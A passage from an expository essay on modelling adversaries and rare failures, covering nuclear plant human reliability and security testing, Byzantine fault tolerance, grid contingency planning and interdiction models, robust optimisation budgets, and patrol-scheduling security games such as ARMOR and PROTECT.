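Most teams in the international study used a method that no other team used, so a poor prediction could come from either the method or the analysts. *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) reports a follow-up in which crews from an American plant used its training simulator and at least two teams applied each method. *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014) explains that this design made it possible to separate the analysts' influence from the method's. Teams using the same method sometimes differed by a factor of ten or more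 on the same action. Only four crews took part, so an action that no crew failed could still have an error probability of 53%.

Such differences between analysts arise easily. Suppose two analysts apply SPAR-H correctly to the same fault and agree that stress is high. One considers the fault moderately complex and the procedures adequate, and gets an error probability of 0.04. The other considers the fault very complex and the procedures poor, and gets 0.34.

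The methods also usually model an average crew, although the crews at Halden differed noticeably. Suppose one crew in ten has an error probability of 0.1 and the others never err. The average error probability is 0.01, but the probability that a randomly chosen crew errs twice in a row is 0.001, ten times what it would be if every crew were average. Some of the dependence between errors in THERP may therefore reflect differences between crews.

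### Errors of commission

The operator errors described so far are mostly *errors of omission*, in which operators fail to do something they should have done. An *error of commission* is a wrong action, such as the one operators took at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. The emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators cut back the flow because an instrument reading made the system seem too full. About half of the core melted.

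Risk assessments cover omissions much better than wrong actions. The procedures list the actions that an accident requires, and the analyst can give each one a probability of failure, but there is no such list of wrong actions. A control room with 1,000 controls has nearly 500,000 pairs that somebody could operate by mistake, and the effect depends on when they do it. THERP includes some simple slips, such as turning the wrong switch, but the operators at Three Mile Island operated the control they intended to and were mistaken about the state of the reactor.

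A worst-case model of operators would cover every wrong action, but its bound would be vacuous because the model would include a crew that switches off every pump. ATHEANA, from the NRC, and CESA, from the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland, are methods meant to narrow the search for wrong actions. An analyst using CESA first looks for actions that would disable a safety function the plant needs, then for situations in which the crew's training or instruments would make such an action seem right. To get the action's probability, the analyst multiplies the probability of the misleading situation by the probability that the crew takes the action in that situation. If a combination of failed sensors has a probability of 0.0001 and would mislead half of all crews, the result is 0.00005.

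This division is sensible because engineers have much better data on sensors than on misjudgements. However, it covers only the misleading situations the analyst thinks of, and before 1979 few people had thought of the one that occurred at Three Mile Island.

### The design basis threat

An employee might also cut back the cooling water on purpose. The probability that operators do so by mistake doesn't measure the risk of sabotage, and the NRC includes such an employee in its model of attackers.

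That model is the *design basis threat*, which has been part of the NRC's regulations since 1979. The public version describes a violent assault by well-trained and dedicated attackers, possibly with help from an insider, as well as vehicle bombs and cyberattacks. Details such as the number of attackers are secret. After a 2005 law required the NRC to reconsider the threat, the NRC revised it to include attackers who split into several teams and enter at several points, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities*.

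Plant owners decide what to protect by identifying *target sets*, which are minimal combinations of equipment and operator actions whose loss would probably damage the core or the spent fuel. Risk assessments contain similar combinations but consider how likely they are to fail by chance. If two pumps each fail with probability 0.001, independently, both fail with probability 0.000001, and an accident analyst may ignore the pair. An attacker who knows that the plant needs one of the two will destroy both. Like the user of Monniaux's photocopier, the attacker looks for a combination that would hardly ever occur by chance.

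The NRC tests the defences with mock assaults, known as *force-on-force* exercises. Its inspectors study the site, use a model of it to discuss possible attacks and, with advice from US special forces, write scenarios aimed at its weaknesses. A mock adversary force then tries to reach a complete target set, using electronic equipment instead of live weapons. In 2025, the defence was effective in 30 of 33 exercises and ineffective in two, according to the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*. In the other exercise, the attackers reached only part of a target set. The figures include one inspection at a fuel factory.

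Two failures in 33 exercises do not mean that a real attack would succeed 6% of the time. The scenarios target known weaknesses, which makes them harder to defend against than many real attacks, but the defenders know that an exercise is coming. Results for a single plant are even less informative. A plant has two exercises every three years, so it needs 21 years to complete 14. If it passes them all, its failure rate could still be 19%, as with the 14 crews.

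Earlier results were much worse. Edwin Lyman (2026) reports in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* that by 1998, mock attackers had achieved their objective at 27 of the 57 plants tested, although the owners had strengthened security beforehand. Lyman directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has long campaigned for stronger security. Mock attacks can find faults in a defence even when nobody knows how likely a real attack is.

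### Should anyone estimate the probability of an attack?

In 2002, the NRC refused to consider terrorism in the environmental review of a proposed fuel storage site in Utah, partly because it saw no meaningful way to determine the risk of attack. The limited data support that view. US power reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without an attack that damaged a core, but the rule of three only shows, with 95% confidence, that such attacks happen no more than about once in 1,300 years per reactor. That upper limit is several times the benchmark for all accidents.

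More data would not fully solve the problem, because attackers respond to defences. Suppose an attacker would succeed at plant A with probability 0.3 and at plant B with probability 0.2, and so chooses A. If the owner of A hires more guards and lowers the probability there to 0.1, the attacker will switch to B. The risk then falls only to 0.2, but an analyst who treats the choice of target as fixed will report 0.1. The September 11 hijackers considered a nuclear plant near New York and, as Lyman recounts, decided against it partly because they wrongly thought that its airspace was protected. No analyst could have inferred this belief from the plant's actual defences. Brown and Cox similarly warned in 2011 that a defender's probabilities reflect what the defender knows, while the attacker acts on other information.

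Ezell and colleagues defended probabilistic methods in 2010, as one useful tool for comparing risks and deciding where to spend money. Any decision about security spending also implies something about the probability of an attack, even if nobody states it. Suppose extra guards would cost $5 million a year and lower an attacker's chance of success by 10 percentage points, and a successful attack would cost $500 billion. The guards are worth their cost if attacks on this plant occur more often than once in

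(0.1 × 500 billion) / 5 million = 10,000 years.

An owner who refuses to hire the guards because of the cost is acting as if attacks were rarer than the *break-even* frequency. This calculation requires only a judgement about whether the true frequency is above or below that threshold, which is easier to defend than an exact figure. It still assumes that the guards would not lead the attacker to choose plant B instead. Models of attackers who choose imperfectly between targets, which security agencies use to plan patrols, account for this shift.

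In 2006, in a case about fuel storage at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, a federal appeals court held that the NRC could not refuse to consider terrorism in its environmental reviews merely because it could not quantify the risk. The court reasoned that the agency already analysed likely forms of attack when it set security rules. Another appeals court sided with the NRC in 2009, mainly because it considered the causal link between renewing a plant's licence and an attack too remote.

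The objections to a precise attack probability seem right, but the design basis threat still depends on a rough judgement of probability, because someone has to decide which capabilities are plausible enough to include. The public cannot check that judgement because the details are secret.

### Beyond the list

A plant that can defeat the design basis threat has a sound defence only against attackers whose capabilities fall within it. The NRC has often expanded this definition after an event. It added vehicle bombs in 1994, a year after terrorists detonated one under the World Trade Center and an intruder drove a car through the gates of Three Mile Island.

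The defined threat excludes some attacks on principle. A 1967 rule exempts owners from defending against an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or another person. The rule arose from a dispute over whether a planned plant in Florida had to withstand an attack from Cuba. NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007) left active defence against aircraft to the military and other federal agencies, and Lyman notes that the NRC has never required plants to defend against attack by jets or drones. The agency does require them to prepare to cool the fuel after explosions or fires destroy large areas of the site. This requirement needs no model of the attacker, because it assumes the damage has already happened.

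In *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), NRC staff plan to limit how many of the defined threat's attributes a mock assault may combine, and to concentrate on the "most probable attributes". They argue that this will make the scenarios more realistic and reasonable for a private security force, but acknowledge that people may think the exercises no longer test the full threat. That concern is justified, because a plant could pass every exercise under such a limit and still lose to an attacker who combines more of those attributes, all of which it is supposed to withstand.

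The staff also proposed to stop labelling exercises effective or ineffective, since the labels encouraged a "win or lose" attitude. The commissioners agreed to change how the NRC describes outcomes. The NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) also states that after the current three-year cycle, the agency will only observe one exercise that the plant runs itself. Lyman objects that this gives owners too many opportunities to make the test easier. The change will also make results from different years hard to compare.

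A rule proposed in June 2026 would make the list even more important. Under NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), an owner could look for *achievable* target sets, which are those the design basis attacker could destroy and whose loss would release enough radiation to exceed a set dose. If a plant would have none even with no guards or operators intervening, it would be exempt from most physical security rules. Other plants would no longer need at least ten armed responders, and some could rely on the police if the commissioners approved. In *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), UCS objects that police may arrive late and lack the training, and that a plant could meet the dose limit even if an attack would have worse consequences than Three Mile Island.

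The exemption is reasonable for a small reactor that cannot release much radiation whatever anyone does to it. If a reactor qualifies only because the design basis threat assumes that attackers lack some tool or weapon, its safety would depend on that assumption, and few guards would be on site if it were wrong. The commissioners scheduled a closed meeting for 26 August 2026 to discuss changes to the design basis threat, according to the NRC's *Full Written Explanation* (2026).

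## Adversaries limited in how many deviations they can make

A budget limits how many agents or components may misbehave, such as one pedestrian at the kerb, but usually not how they misbehave. A design basis threat, by contrast, limits what an attacker can do. Designers of fault-tolerant computers and power grids have relied on budgets for decades.

### Computers that send conflicting messages

Some aircraft carry several computers that vote on what to do, so that one failure does no harm. If one computer stops working, the others can easily outvote it. A computer that sends different values to different computers is harder to handle, because the working computers may then count different votes.

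*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes generals who surround a city and communicate by messenger. A commander sends an order to the lieutenants, but any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor who sends false messages. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, that order must be the one the commander sent. A system that meets both conditions despite traitors is *Byzantine fault tolerant*. If the messages carry no signatures, tolerating f traitors requires at least 3f + 1 participants.

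Three participants, a commander and two lieutenants, cannot tolerate even one liar. Suppose the first lieutenant receives the order "attack" and hears from the second lieutenant that the commander's order was "retreat". If the commander is loyal and the second lieutenant is lying, the first must attack. But the commander may instead be the traitor and have sent each lieutenant a different order. The first lieutenant receives the same messages in both cases, so he must attack in both. By the same reasoning, the second lieutenant must obey the order to retreat. A traitorous commander can therefore make one loyal lieutenant attack while the other retreats.

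The result extends to larger groups. If some method let 3f participants tolerate f traitors, three generals could use it by each playing the parts of f participants. One traitor among the three would corrupt only f parts, which the method tolerates, so three generals could cope with one traitor. Since they can't, no such method exists. According to a note on Pease, Shostak and Lamport's *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, engineers had generally assumed until then that three computers were enough to tolerate one fault.

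With four generals, the three lieutenants tell each other which order they received, and each follows the majority. If the commander is loyal, each loyal lieutenant has at least two true reports out of three. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and compare the same three reports, so they reach the same decision. This takes nine messages, compared with 156 for two traitors among seven generals and 3,609 for three among ten.

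Signatures that nobody can forge make the problem easier, because a lieutenant can no longer misreport the commander's order. Pease and colleagues then needed only 2f + 1 participants. Every version also relies on assumptions about the network. For unsigned messages, Lamport and colleagues assume that every message arrives unchanged, that the receiver knows who sent it, and that the receiver can tell when one is missing. A traitor who could alter other people's messages would break the guarantee even if the number of traitors stayed within the limit.

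A more recent use of such limits is in multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which AI agents learn by trial and error to act together. *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (Sun et al., 2023) considers an attacker who can rewrite the messages from fewer than half of an agent's teammates. The agent computes an action, such as a steering angle, from each small subset of the messages and takes the median. If more than half of the subsets contain no false message, the median lies within the range of actions that true messages alone would produce.

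If one of ten teammates is a liar, the agent can base each answer on four messages, since 60% of the four-message subsets exclude the liar. With four liars among the ten, only a third of pairs exclude all of them, so the agent has to base each answer on a single message. Guarding against more liars therefore means basing each answer on fewer messages, even when every teammate is honest.

### Surviving any single failure

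Power grids usually follow the *N−1 rule*, under which a grid with N components must keep working after losing any one of them. The rule applies whatever the cause, from a fallen tree to sabotage. NERC's *TPL-001-5.1*, the planning standard for the North American grid since July 2023, also covers some cases with two failures.

| What the grid loses | May planners let other customers lose power? |
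|---|---|
| One generator, line or transformer | Only in limited circumstances |
| A generator, then another component after operators have adjusted the grid | Only in limited circumstances |
| A line or transformer, then another after adjustments | Yes |
| Two circuits on the same towers | Yes |
| Two components before operators can adjust | No set requirement |
| Two power stations because of a wildfire or cyberattack | No set requirement |

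"Other customers" here excludes those who depended directly on the failed equipment. In the first four cases, the failure must not set off a cascade, in which overloaded or unstable equipment keeps disconnecting. NERC calls the last two cases "extreme events". Planners must study the extreme events likely to have the worst effects. If one would cause a cascade, they must consider remedies, but they don't have to prevent the cascade.

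The N−1 rule limits how many failures can happen at once, not the total. Once operators have redirected power after a failure, the grid should be ready for the next one. This makes the rule far more practical than a limit of one failure a year, but the guarantee depends on operators having enough time between failures.

Under an *N−k rule*, a power grid must survive the loss of any k components. Checking every combination by brute force soon becomes impossible as k grows. A grid with 6,000 lines and transformers has 18 million pairs of components and 36 billion sets of three.

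### Searching for the worst attack on a grid

Salmeron, Wood and Baldick (2004), in *Analysis of Electric Grid Security Under Terrorist Threat*, search for the most damaging combination with an *attacker-defender model*. The attacker chooses which components to destroy, and the grid's operator then redirects power to keep the damage as low as possible:

max over attacks x of [min over power flows y of cost(x, y)].

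The cost comes mostly from demand that the grid can no longer meet. An attack is possible only if Σ rᵢxᵢ ≤ M, where M is the number of attackers, rᵢ is the number needed to destroy component i, and xᵢ is 1 if they attack it and 0 otherwise. In one example, destroying an overhead line takes one attacker, a transformer two and a substation three.

They applied this to a standard test grid with a demand of 2,850 megawatts and six attackers. Cutting six lines left 48% of demand unmet. Destroying a substation and three lines left 44% unmet at first but did more harm in the long run, because in the model a substation's transformers take 32 days to replace and a line takes three days to repair.

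When the model counted all the energy lost until repairs were complete, the worst attack it found hit equipment at two substations and one line, and deprived customers of 557,712 megawatt-hours. If the defender made both substations invulnerable, the loss from the worst attack it found fell by 51%, to 272,160 megawatt-hours. These results help in deciding what to protect, but they don't guarantee safety, because the search used a heuristic and six attackers might be able to do more damage than it found.

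*Worst-Case Interdiction Analysis of Large-Scale Electric Power Grids* (Salmeron, Wood and Baldick, 2009) added an upper bound on the damage an attack could do. It used data from a real US regional grid with a peak load of nearly 70,000 megawatts. Under its assumptions about the resources needed to destroy each component, 15 units were enough to destroy six lines, three junctions and a substation, which left nearly 8,400 megawatts of demand unmet. After an hour of computing, the bound still did not rule out an attack about a tenth worse. An attacker who wanted lasting damage would destroy five substations instead, leaving 1,095 gigawatt-hours of demand unmet rather than 232.

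The upper bound assumes that destroying equipment never reduces customers' supply by more than the power that equipment was carrying. Salmeron and colleagues acknowledge that this can be false. For example, losing a generator that relieves a congested line may force other generators to cut their output. They never saw the bound fail in thousands of calculations, which is good evidence that it holds for this grid but not a proof.

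Both models also leave out cascading failures. Salmeron and colleagues reason that operators can deal with a cascade's effects within hours or days, while replacing transformers may take weeks or months. Leaving cascades out makes sense for estimating long-term losses, but the results then give no upper bound on how many people might lose power immediately after an attack.

### When everything deviates a little

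Counting failures suits equipment that either works or doesn't. But electricity demand almost always differs a little from the forecast, so a budget that allowed only a few deviations of any size would be used up immediately. *The Price of Robustness* (Bertsimas and Sim, 2004) offers a way to budget for such quantities.

Suppose a grid supplies 200 towns, and each is forecast to use 10 megawatts but may use up to 2 more or 2 less. The forecast total is 2,000 megawatts, and the worst case is 2,400. Bertsimas and Sim choose a number Γ (gamma) and plan for any Γ towns to reach their upper limit while the others match the forecast. The grid then needs a capacity of 2,000 + 2Γ megawatts.

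In general, a plan must keep a sum Σ aⱼxⱼ within a limit b, where each x is a decision and each a is an uncertain quantity. If dⱼ is the largest possible deviation of aⱼ from its forecast, the plan must satisfy

Σ aⱼxⱼ + max over sets S of at most Γ items of Σ dⱼ|xⱼ| ≤ b,

with every a at its forecast value and the second sum running over the items in S. The maximum picks out the Γ deviations that would do the most harm. Bertsimas and Sim showed how to turn this condition into ordinary linear constraints, so it remains practical for large problems.

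If the n quantities deviate independently, and upward and downward deviations are equally likely, the probability of exceeding the limit is at most

exp(−Γ²/2n).

For a risk of 1% with 200 towns, Γ must be √(2 × 200 × ln 100), or about 43, so the grid needs 2,086 megawatts instead of 2,400. This is enough even if all 200 towns deviate from the forecast at once, because independent increases and decreases mostly cancel, and the total rarely exceeds what 43 full increases would add. The bound is cautious. If every town used either 2 megawatts more or 2 less than forecast with equal chance, the risk would be about 0.1%.

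The necessary Γ grows with the square root of n, so budgets help most when there are many agents. For a 1% risk, the formula requires protection against 3% of 10,000 deviations, 21% of 200, and 96% of 10. With 10 pedestrians, a design based on this formula would be almost as conservative as a worst-case design.

### Lightning does not strike twice

*Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (Mannor, Mebel and Xu, 2012) lets an adversary depart from the expected probabilities at most D times over a sequence of decisions, whereas the interval models of drone operators let it choose the worst probabilities at every step.

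Suppose a helicopter has to make two more flights. On each, the crew can use a mountain pass, which takes 10 minutes normally and 25 in a storm, or a valley, which always takes 20. If storms may occur on both flights, the best guaranteed total is 40 minutes, using the valley twice. If at most one storm can occur, the crew should start with the pass. If there is a storm on that flight, there can't be another, so the crew can take the pass again for a total of 35 minutes. If there is no storm, the crew takes the valley and finishes in 30. Limiting the number of storms to one therefore lowers the best guaranteed total from 40 minutes to 35.

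To calculate this, the planner adds the remaining budget d to the description of the situation and works backwards. With n flights left, the shortest time the crew can guarantee is

v(n, d) = min over routes of max{normal time + v(n − 1, d), storm time + v(n − 1, d − 1)}.

When the adversary has no deviations left (d = 0), only the normal time counts. The full method also averages over chance outcomes. It needs D + 1 values for each situation instead of one, because d can range from 0 to D, but this is manageable when D is small.

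That method requires the crew to notice each storm. Mannor and colleagues also consider a version in which an adversary chooses in advance which situations will deviate and the decision maker never finds out. That problem is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. Under a shared budget, a deviation in one situation leaves fewer for the others, so a verifier can no longer find the worst case for each situation separately and has to consider combinations. This takes more computation but allows less cautious plans, because the model no longer assumes that everything goes wrong at once.

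*Robust Markov Decision Processes: An Introduction using Convex Optimization and Game Theory* (Grand-Clément, 2026) treats the need to observe deviations as an important limitation. Unlike a storm, a change in a person's reliability usually isn't obvious. If a drone operator's chance of missing an alert rises from 0.05 to 0.10, a missed alert is only weak evidence of the change, so the planner cannot tell how much of the budget is left. The method therefore suits visible events, such as a pedestrian stepping out, better than gradual changes, such as fatigue.

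Mannor and colleagues also give a formula for choosing the budget D. If each of 100 steps deviates independently with probability 0.02, the formula gives a budget of eight, which covers all deviations with a probability of at least 99%, though an exact calculation shows that six is enough. In simulations of a shop with occasional sudden rushes of customers, a policy based on a well-chosen budget did about as well as one given the frequency of rushes. Policies that ignored rushes or prepared for one every day did worse.

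### When failures have a common cause

The formulas for Γ and D both assume that deviations are independent. Suppose a heatwave raises demand in all 200 towns by 2 megawatts on one day in 20, and mild weather lowers it by the same amount equally often. Each town's record still looks symmetric, but total demand reaches 2,400 megawatts on 5% of days, so a grid built for 2,086 megawatts fails at least five times as often as its designer intended. Kang (2025), in *NERC Reliability Standard TPL-008-1*, explains that NERC's new standard for extreme heat and cold fills a gap in the existing planning rules.

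Computers share causes of failure too. If each of four computers fails independently with probability 0.001, the probability that two or more fail is about 0.000006. Seven computers can tolerate two faults, and the risk of exceeding that budget is about 0.00000004. But if 5% of each computer's failures come from a software bug that makes them all fail together, the risk is about 0.00005 with either four computers or seven. On the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, the main and backup navigation computers ran the same software and shut down from the same error, and the rocket was lost. Copies of one AI model may also fail together.

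A shared cause played a large part in the blackout of 28 April 2025, when mainland Spain and Portugal lost all grid power. The trade publication Digital Substation reports that Spain lost 25,638 megawatts of load and Portugal lost 5,900, in a cascade that took about 90 seconds. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, published an expert panel's conclusion that many factors interacted, including oscillations, poor voltage control and disconnecting generators.

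Generators and solar installations have protective devices that disconnect them when the voltage gets too high, so a rise in voltage can disconnect many at once. In Spain, the disconnections drove the voltage up further. World Game Workshop's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* reports that manufacturers' data showed many solar inverters tripping because of high voltage. Small installations may trip even while the voltage on the transmission grid is within its limits. A planner who counts each disconnection as a separate, unlikely failure would badly underestimate the risk of many disconnecting at once. Planning for two or three failures instead of one would probably have helped less than controlling the voltage better.

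A planner can reduce the problem by counting causes of failure instead of failed components. For example, NERC treats the loss of two circuits on the same towers as one event, although it exempts circuits that share towers for a mile or less. This works for causes the planner has identified, but the budget may still fail because of a cause nobody has identified.

### Attackers who can pay for more

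Independent failures quickly become less likely as their number rises, but an attacker's costs may rise only in proportion. Suppose corrupting one computer costs $10,000. A group of four can tolerate one corrupted computer, so an attacker has to corrupt two, for $20,000. A group of 31 can tolerate ten, so an attacker has to corrupt 11, for $110,000. If computers failed independently with probability 0.001, the chance of 11 or more failures among 31 would be about 10⁻²⁵, but an attacker who could steal $1 million would still profit from spending the $110,000.

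Making many deviations can take an attacker little more effort than making one. Once an attacker has found a flaw in one computer, breaking into others with the same software may take almost no extra effort. And if anyone can join a network for free, an attacker can create as many false participants as necessary, so it isn't credible to assume a limit on their number. Some networks therefore require each participant to pay a deposit.

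If corrupting a computer costs c and a successful attack is worth V, a system that tolerates f corrupted computers deters an attacker who only wants money when (f + 1)c exceeds V, but a terrorist may not care about profit. For attacks on power grids, Salmeron and colleagues suggest setting the budget M from intelligence about attackers or from a general assumption, such as three attacks at once. They argue that preparing for the worst attack within the budget is safer than guessing an attacker's motives. Choosing the budget still requires guessing the attacker's means, however. In their study of the regional grid, each additional three units of resources raised the immediate loss of power by 14% to 102%. They therefore recommend prioritizing equipment that remains critical across a wide range of budgets.

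## Patrols against attackers who are not perfectly rational

Salmeron and colleagues modelled attackers who could destroy whatever their budget allowed, and the planner prepared for the worst combination of targets. Police, coastguards and park rangers instead expect an attack on one place out of many. They have too few patrols to guard every place, so they vary where they patrol to make it harder for the attacker to predict where they will be. How they should divide their time depends on how well the attacker chooses a target.

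Researchers model patrolling as a *Stackelberg security game*. The defender moves first by fixing the probability of guarding each target. The attacker watches long enough to learn these probabilities, then picks a target without knowing where the guards will be that day.

### One guard and two targets

One guard protects two targets, worth 10 and 4. The defender loses a target's full value only if it is attacked while unguarded. If the guard covers the first target with probability x and the second otherwise, the defender loses 10(1 − x) on average from an attack on the first and 4x from an attack on the second.

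A perfect attacker attacks the target where the defender's expected loss is higher. The defender does best against this attacker by making the two expected losses equal, which happens at x = 10/14, or about 0.714. The expected loss is then 2.86 against any attacker, because it is the same at both targets.

If the attacker picks a target at random, the expected loss is the average of the losses at the two targets, 5 − 3x. It reaches its minimum of 2 when the guard always covers the first target. But a perfectly rational attacker who notices this will attack the second target every time, causing a loss of 4.

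Quantal response models attackers who fall between choosing targets at random and always choosing the best one. Here the attacker's utility is the defender's loss, and the parameter λ measures how reliably the attacker picks the target that causes the greater loss.

| Attacker the defender plans for | Probability of guarding the first target | Loss if the attacker is as assumed | Loss if the attacker is perfect |
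|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.714 | 2.86 | 2.86 |
| Quantal, λ = 0.5 | 0.778 | 2.76 | 3.11 |
| Quantal, λ = 0.2 | 0.872 | 2.62 | 3.49 |
| Random | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The difference between the last two columns is the plan's *exploitability*, meaning how much worse it does against an opponent who knows its assumptions than against the behaviour it was designed for. With the plan for λ = 0.5, the defender loses 0.09 less than with the cautious plan if the model is right, and 0.25 more if the attacker is perfectly rational. The model does not have to be exact, because the plan for λ = 0.5 beats the cautious one as long as the true λ is below about 1.04.

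### Checkpoints at Los Angeles airport

The first of these systems in regular use was designed for perfectly rational attackers. *Deployed ARMOR Protection* (Pita, Jain and colleagues) describes software that has chosen the sites of police checkpoints on the roads into Los Angeles International Airport since August 2007, and has assigned dog patrols to terminals since November of that year.

ARMOR allows for several types of attacker, such as a well-funded terrorist group and an amateur. Each type has its own payoffs and a probability that the police are facing it, but every type responds perfectly to the schedule. The payoffs depend on the damage an attack would do and on the chance of catching the attacker, which falls when traffic is heavy. The largest game had 784 possible police deployments, and each attacker could attack one of seven terminals or stay away.

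In the model, three dog teams that followed ARMOR's schedule protected the airport better than six that chose terminals uniformly at random. That comparison uses the same payoffs and perfectly rational attackers that the software had optimised the schedule for, so it doesn't show how either schedule would perform against real people. With two types of attacker, changing the probability of either from 10% to 90% hardly altered the schedule.

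Before ARMOR, the police tended to alternate checkpoints, so one open one day would be closed the next. An attacker could learn that pattern in a few days, so breaking it was probably an improvement however rational the attacker was. Officers made several arrests at the new checkpoints, mostly of people bringing weapons to the airport, but Pita and colleagues caution that they cannot attribute the arrests to the schedule without a controlled experiment.

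### Quantal response in Boston harbour

The US Coast Guard began using a related system, PROTECT, in Boston in April 2011. Shieh, An and colleagues (2012), in *PROTECT in the Ports of Boston, New York and Beyond*, believe it was the first real-world security system to use quantal response. The port has nine patrol areas, and risk analysts gave each target a value based on possible deaths and economic damage.

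The researchers had no attacks from which to estimate λ, the behavioural model's only parameter, so they relied on expert judgement. Coast Guard experts ruled out an attacker who chooses at random and one who never errs. With the Boston payoffs, an attacker with λ = 4 already chooses the same target almost always, so the researchers used a range from 0.5 to 4. They then chose 1.5, the value whose patrol plan did best on average across that range.

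In simulations, the plan for λ = 1.5 did better than a plan for perfect attackers across the whole range. The Boston game was *zero-sum*, so the attacker gained exactly what the defender lost. In such a game, the plan for a perfect attacker also has the best worst-case guarantee, so no other plan can beat it against attackers who choose well enough.

That guarantee assumes that patrols take place as planned, but crews are sometimes called away. The cautious plan is sensitive to this because it makes several targets equally attractive. In the two-target example, if the guard covers the first target 10 percentage points less than planned, a perfect attacker chooses it and the loss rises from 2.86 to 3.86. If the guard covers it 10 points more and the second target no less, the attacker chooses the second and the loss stays at 2.86, so errors can raise the loss but not lower it. When Shieh and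 colleagues added patrol errors of up to 10 or 20 percentage points, the plan for λ = 1.5 did better than the cautious plan at every λ they tested, up to 6.

The Coast Guard's evidence from the port is encouraging but hard to interpret. Patrol records from before PROTECT show a weekly pattern with few patrols on one day, and this pattern later disappeared. A team of mock attackers judged that deterrence had improved. Crews also reported more illegal activity, having had no documented reports of it before. But the mock attackers had also given the crews better guidance on how to patrol, so the schedule was not the only change. None of this evidence tests whether terrorists choose targets as the formula predicts.

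The officers found randomness hard to judge. One asked whether the program was faulty because none of 60 test patrols started at 4 a.m. or 4 p.m. If patrols are equally likely to start at each of the 24 hours, about two hours should have no starts among 60 patrols.

New York adopted the system in early 2012, and the Coast Guard then decided to extend it to Los Angeles and Long Beach, according to The Maritime Executive's *USC Engineered AntiTerrorism System Deployed at Ports of Los Angeles*.

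### Capping the cost of an attacker's mistake

A perfectly rational attacker is the worst case only if the attacker's goal is to harm the defender as much as possible. If the attacker has other goals, perfect rationality is an assumption about how the attacker will behave, and relying on it can be risky.

In the two-target example, suppose the defender still loses 10 at the first target and 4 at the second, but the attacker values both at 4. A perfect attacker then goes wherever the guard is less often. If the defender guards the first target slightly more than half the time, this attacker chooses the second, and the defender's expected loss is only about 2. But an attacker who overlooks the small difference and attacks the first target gives up almost nothing, while the defender's expected loss rises to about 5.

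An early remedy, COBRA, prepares for any choice that brings the attacker within a fixed margin of the best one. It offers no protection against choices just outside that margin. Pita, John and colleagues, in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, replaced the fixed margin with a sliding limit in a method called MATCH. For every target the attacker might choose by mistake, the plan must satisfy

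defender's extra loss ≤ β · attacker's sacrifice.

The extra loss is how much more the defender loses than if the attacker had chosen perfectly, and the sacrifice is what the attacker gives up by choosing imperfectly. A small sacrifice by the attacker can therefore add only a little to the defender's loss. Among the plans that meet this condition, MATCH picks the one that does best against a perfect attacker.

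With β = 1, the defender guards the first target with probability 0.636. It loses 2.55 if the attacker chooses the second target and 3.64 if the attacker mistakenly chooses the first. The mistake adds 1.09 to the defender's loss, the same amount the attacker gives up. With β = 0, the defender accepts no extra loss from any mistake, so it returns to guarding the first target with probability 0.714 and loses 2.86 whichever target is attacked. If β is very large, the limit has almost no effect, and the defender uses the plan for a perfectly rational attacker.

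MATCH needs no probabilities for the attacker's choices, and a defender with no data can still choose β. But it does need the attacker's payoffs, because the sacrifice depends on them. If the attacker values the first target more than the defender thinks, attacking it may not be a mistake, and the limit no longer holds.

### Experiments with human players

To compare MATCH with quantal response, Pita and colleagues recruited players on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each player attacked one of eight gates protected by three guards, after seeing the rewards, the penalties and the exact probability of a guard at each gate. Players received $1.50 plus a bonus based on their results. The researchers removed anyone who missed the obvious choice in two easy games. 363 people played 8,823 games in 104 settings with different payoffs.

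In 100 of the settings, chosen to cover a wide range of payoffs, MATCH gave the defender a significantly better average result than quantal response 42 times and a significantly worse one six times. The other 52 showed no significant difference. Some of the six may be due to chance, because a test at the 5% level finds a difference in about five of 100 cases even when none exists.

Quantal response did badly because it predicted the players' choices poorly, with significant differences between the two in 83 of the 100 settings. The researchers had used the same λ of 0.75 everywhere, so they re-estimated it separately for 15 settings. The new values ranged from 0.01 to 1.39, which suggests that λ measured in one situation is a poor guide to another. Even with these values, MATCH was significantly better in eight of the 15 settings and never significantly worse. This comparison was somewhat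 unfair to quantal response, because MATCH had already won in all 15 settings.

A year later, a team that included some of the same researchers defended behavioural models. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, kept the exponential formula but changed the utility inside it. Ordinary quantal response assumes that people work out the expected value of each target, multiplying rewards and penalties by their probabilities. The new version, *subjective utility quantal response*, assumes that they simply add up what they see:

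utility = −9.85 · (probability of a guard) + 0.37 · reward + 0.15 · penalty.

The weights came from 33 players in ten games. Penalties are negative numbers, so a harsher penalty makes a target less attractive. Raising the probability of a guard by 10 percentage points puts players off as much as lowering the reward by 2.7 points, on a scale that runs to 10. The model's predictions fitted the players' choices in 51% of 100 test settings, against 8% for ordinary quantal response. (Pita and colleagues' own test had put that second figure at 17%.)

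Nguyen and colleagues then ran new experiments with 547 players and 11,102 games in all. The table shows the number of settings in which one method gave the defender a significantly better average result.

| Model and players | Settings | Model better | No clear difference | MATCH better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantal response, online players, 8 targets | 100 | 6 | 52 | 42 |
| Subjective utility, online players, 8 targets | 22 | 13 | 8 | 1 |
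| Subjective utility, intelligence experts, 8 targets | 22 | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Subjective utility, online players, 24 targets | 22 | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| The same with re-estimated weights | 22 | 11 | 10 | 1 |

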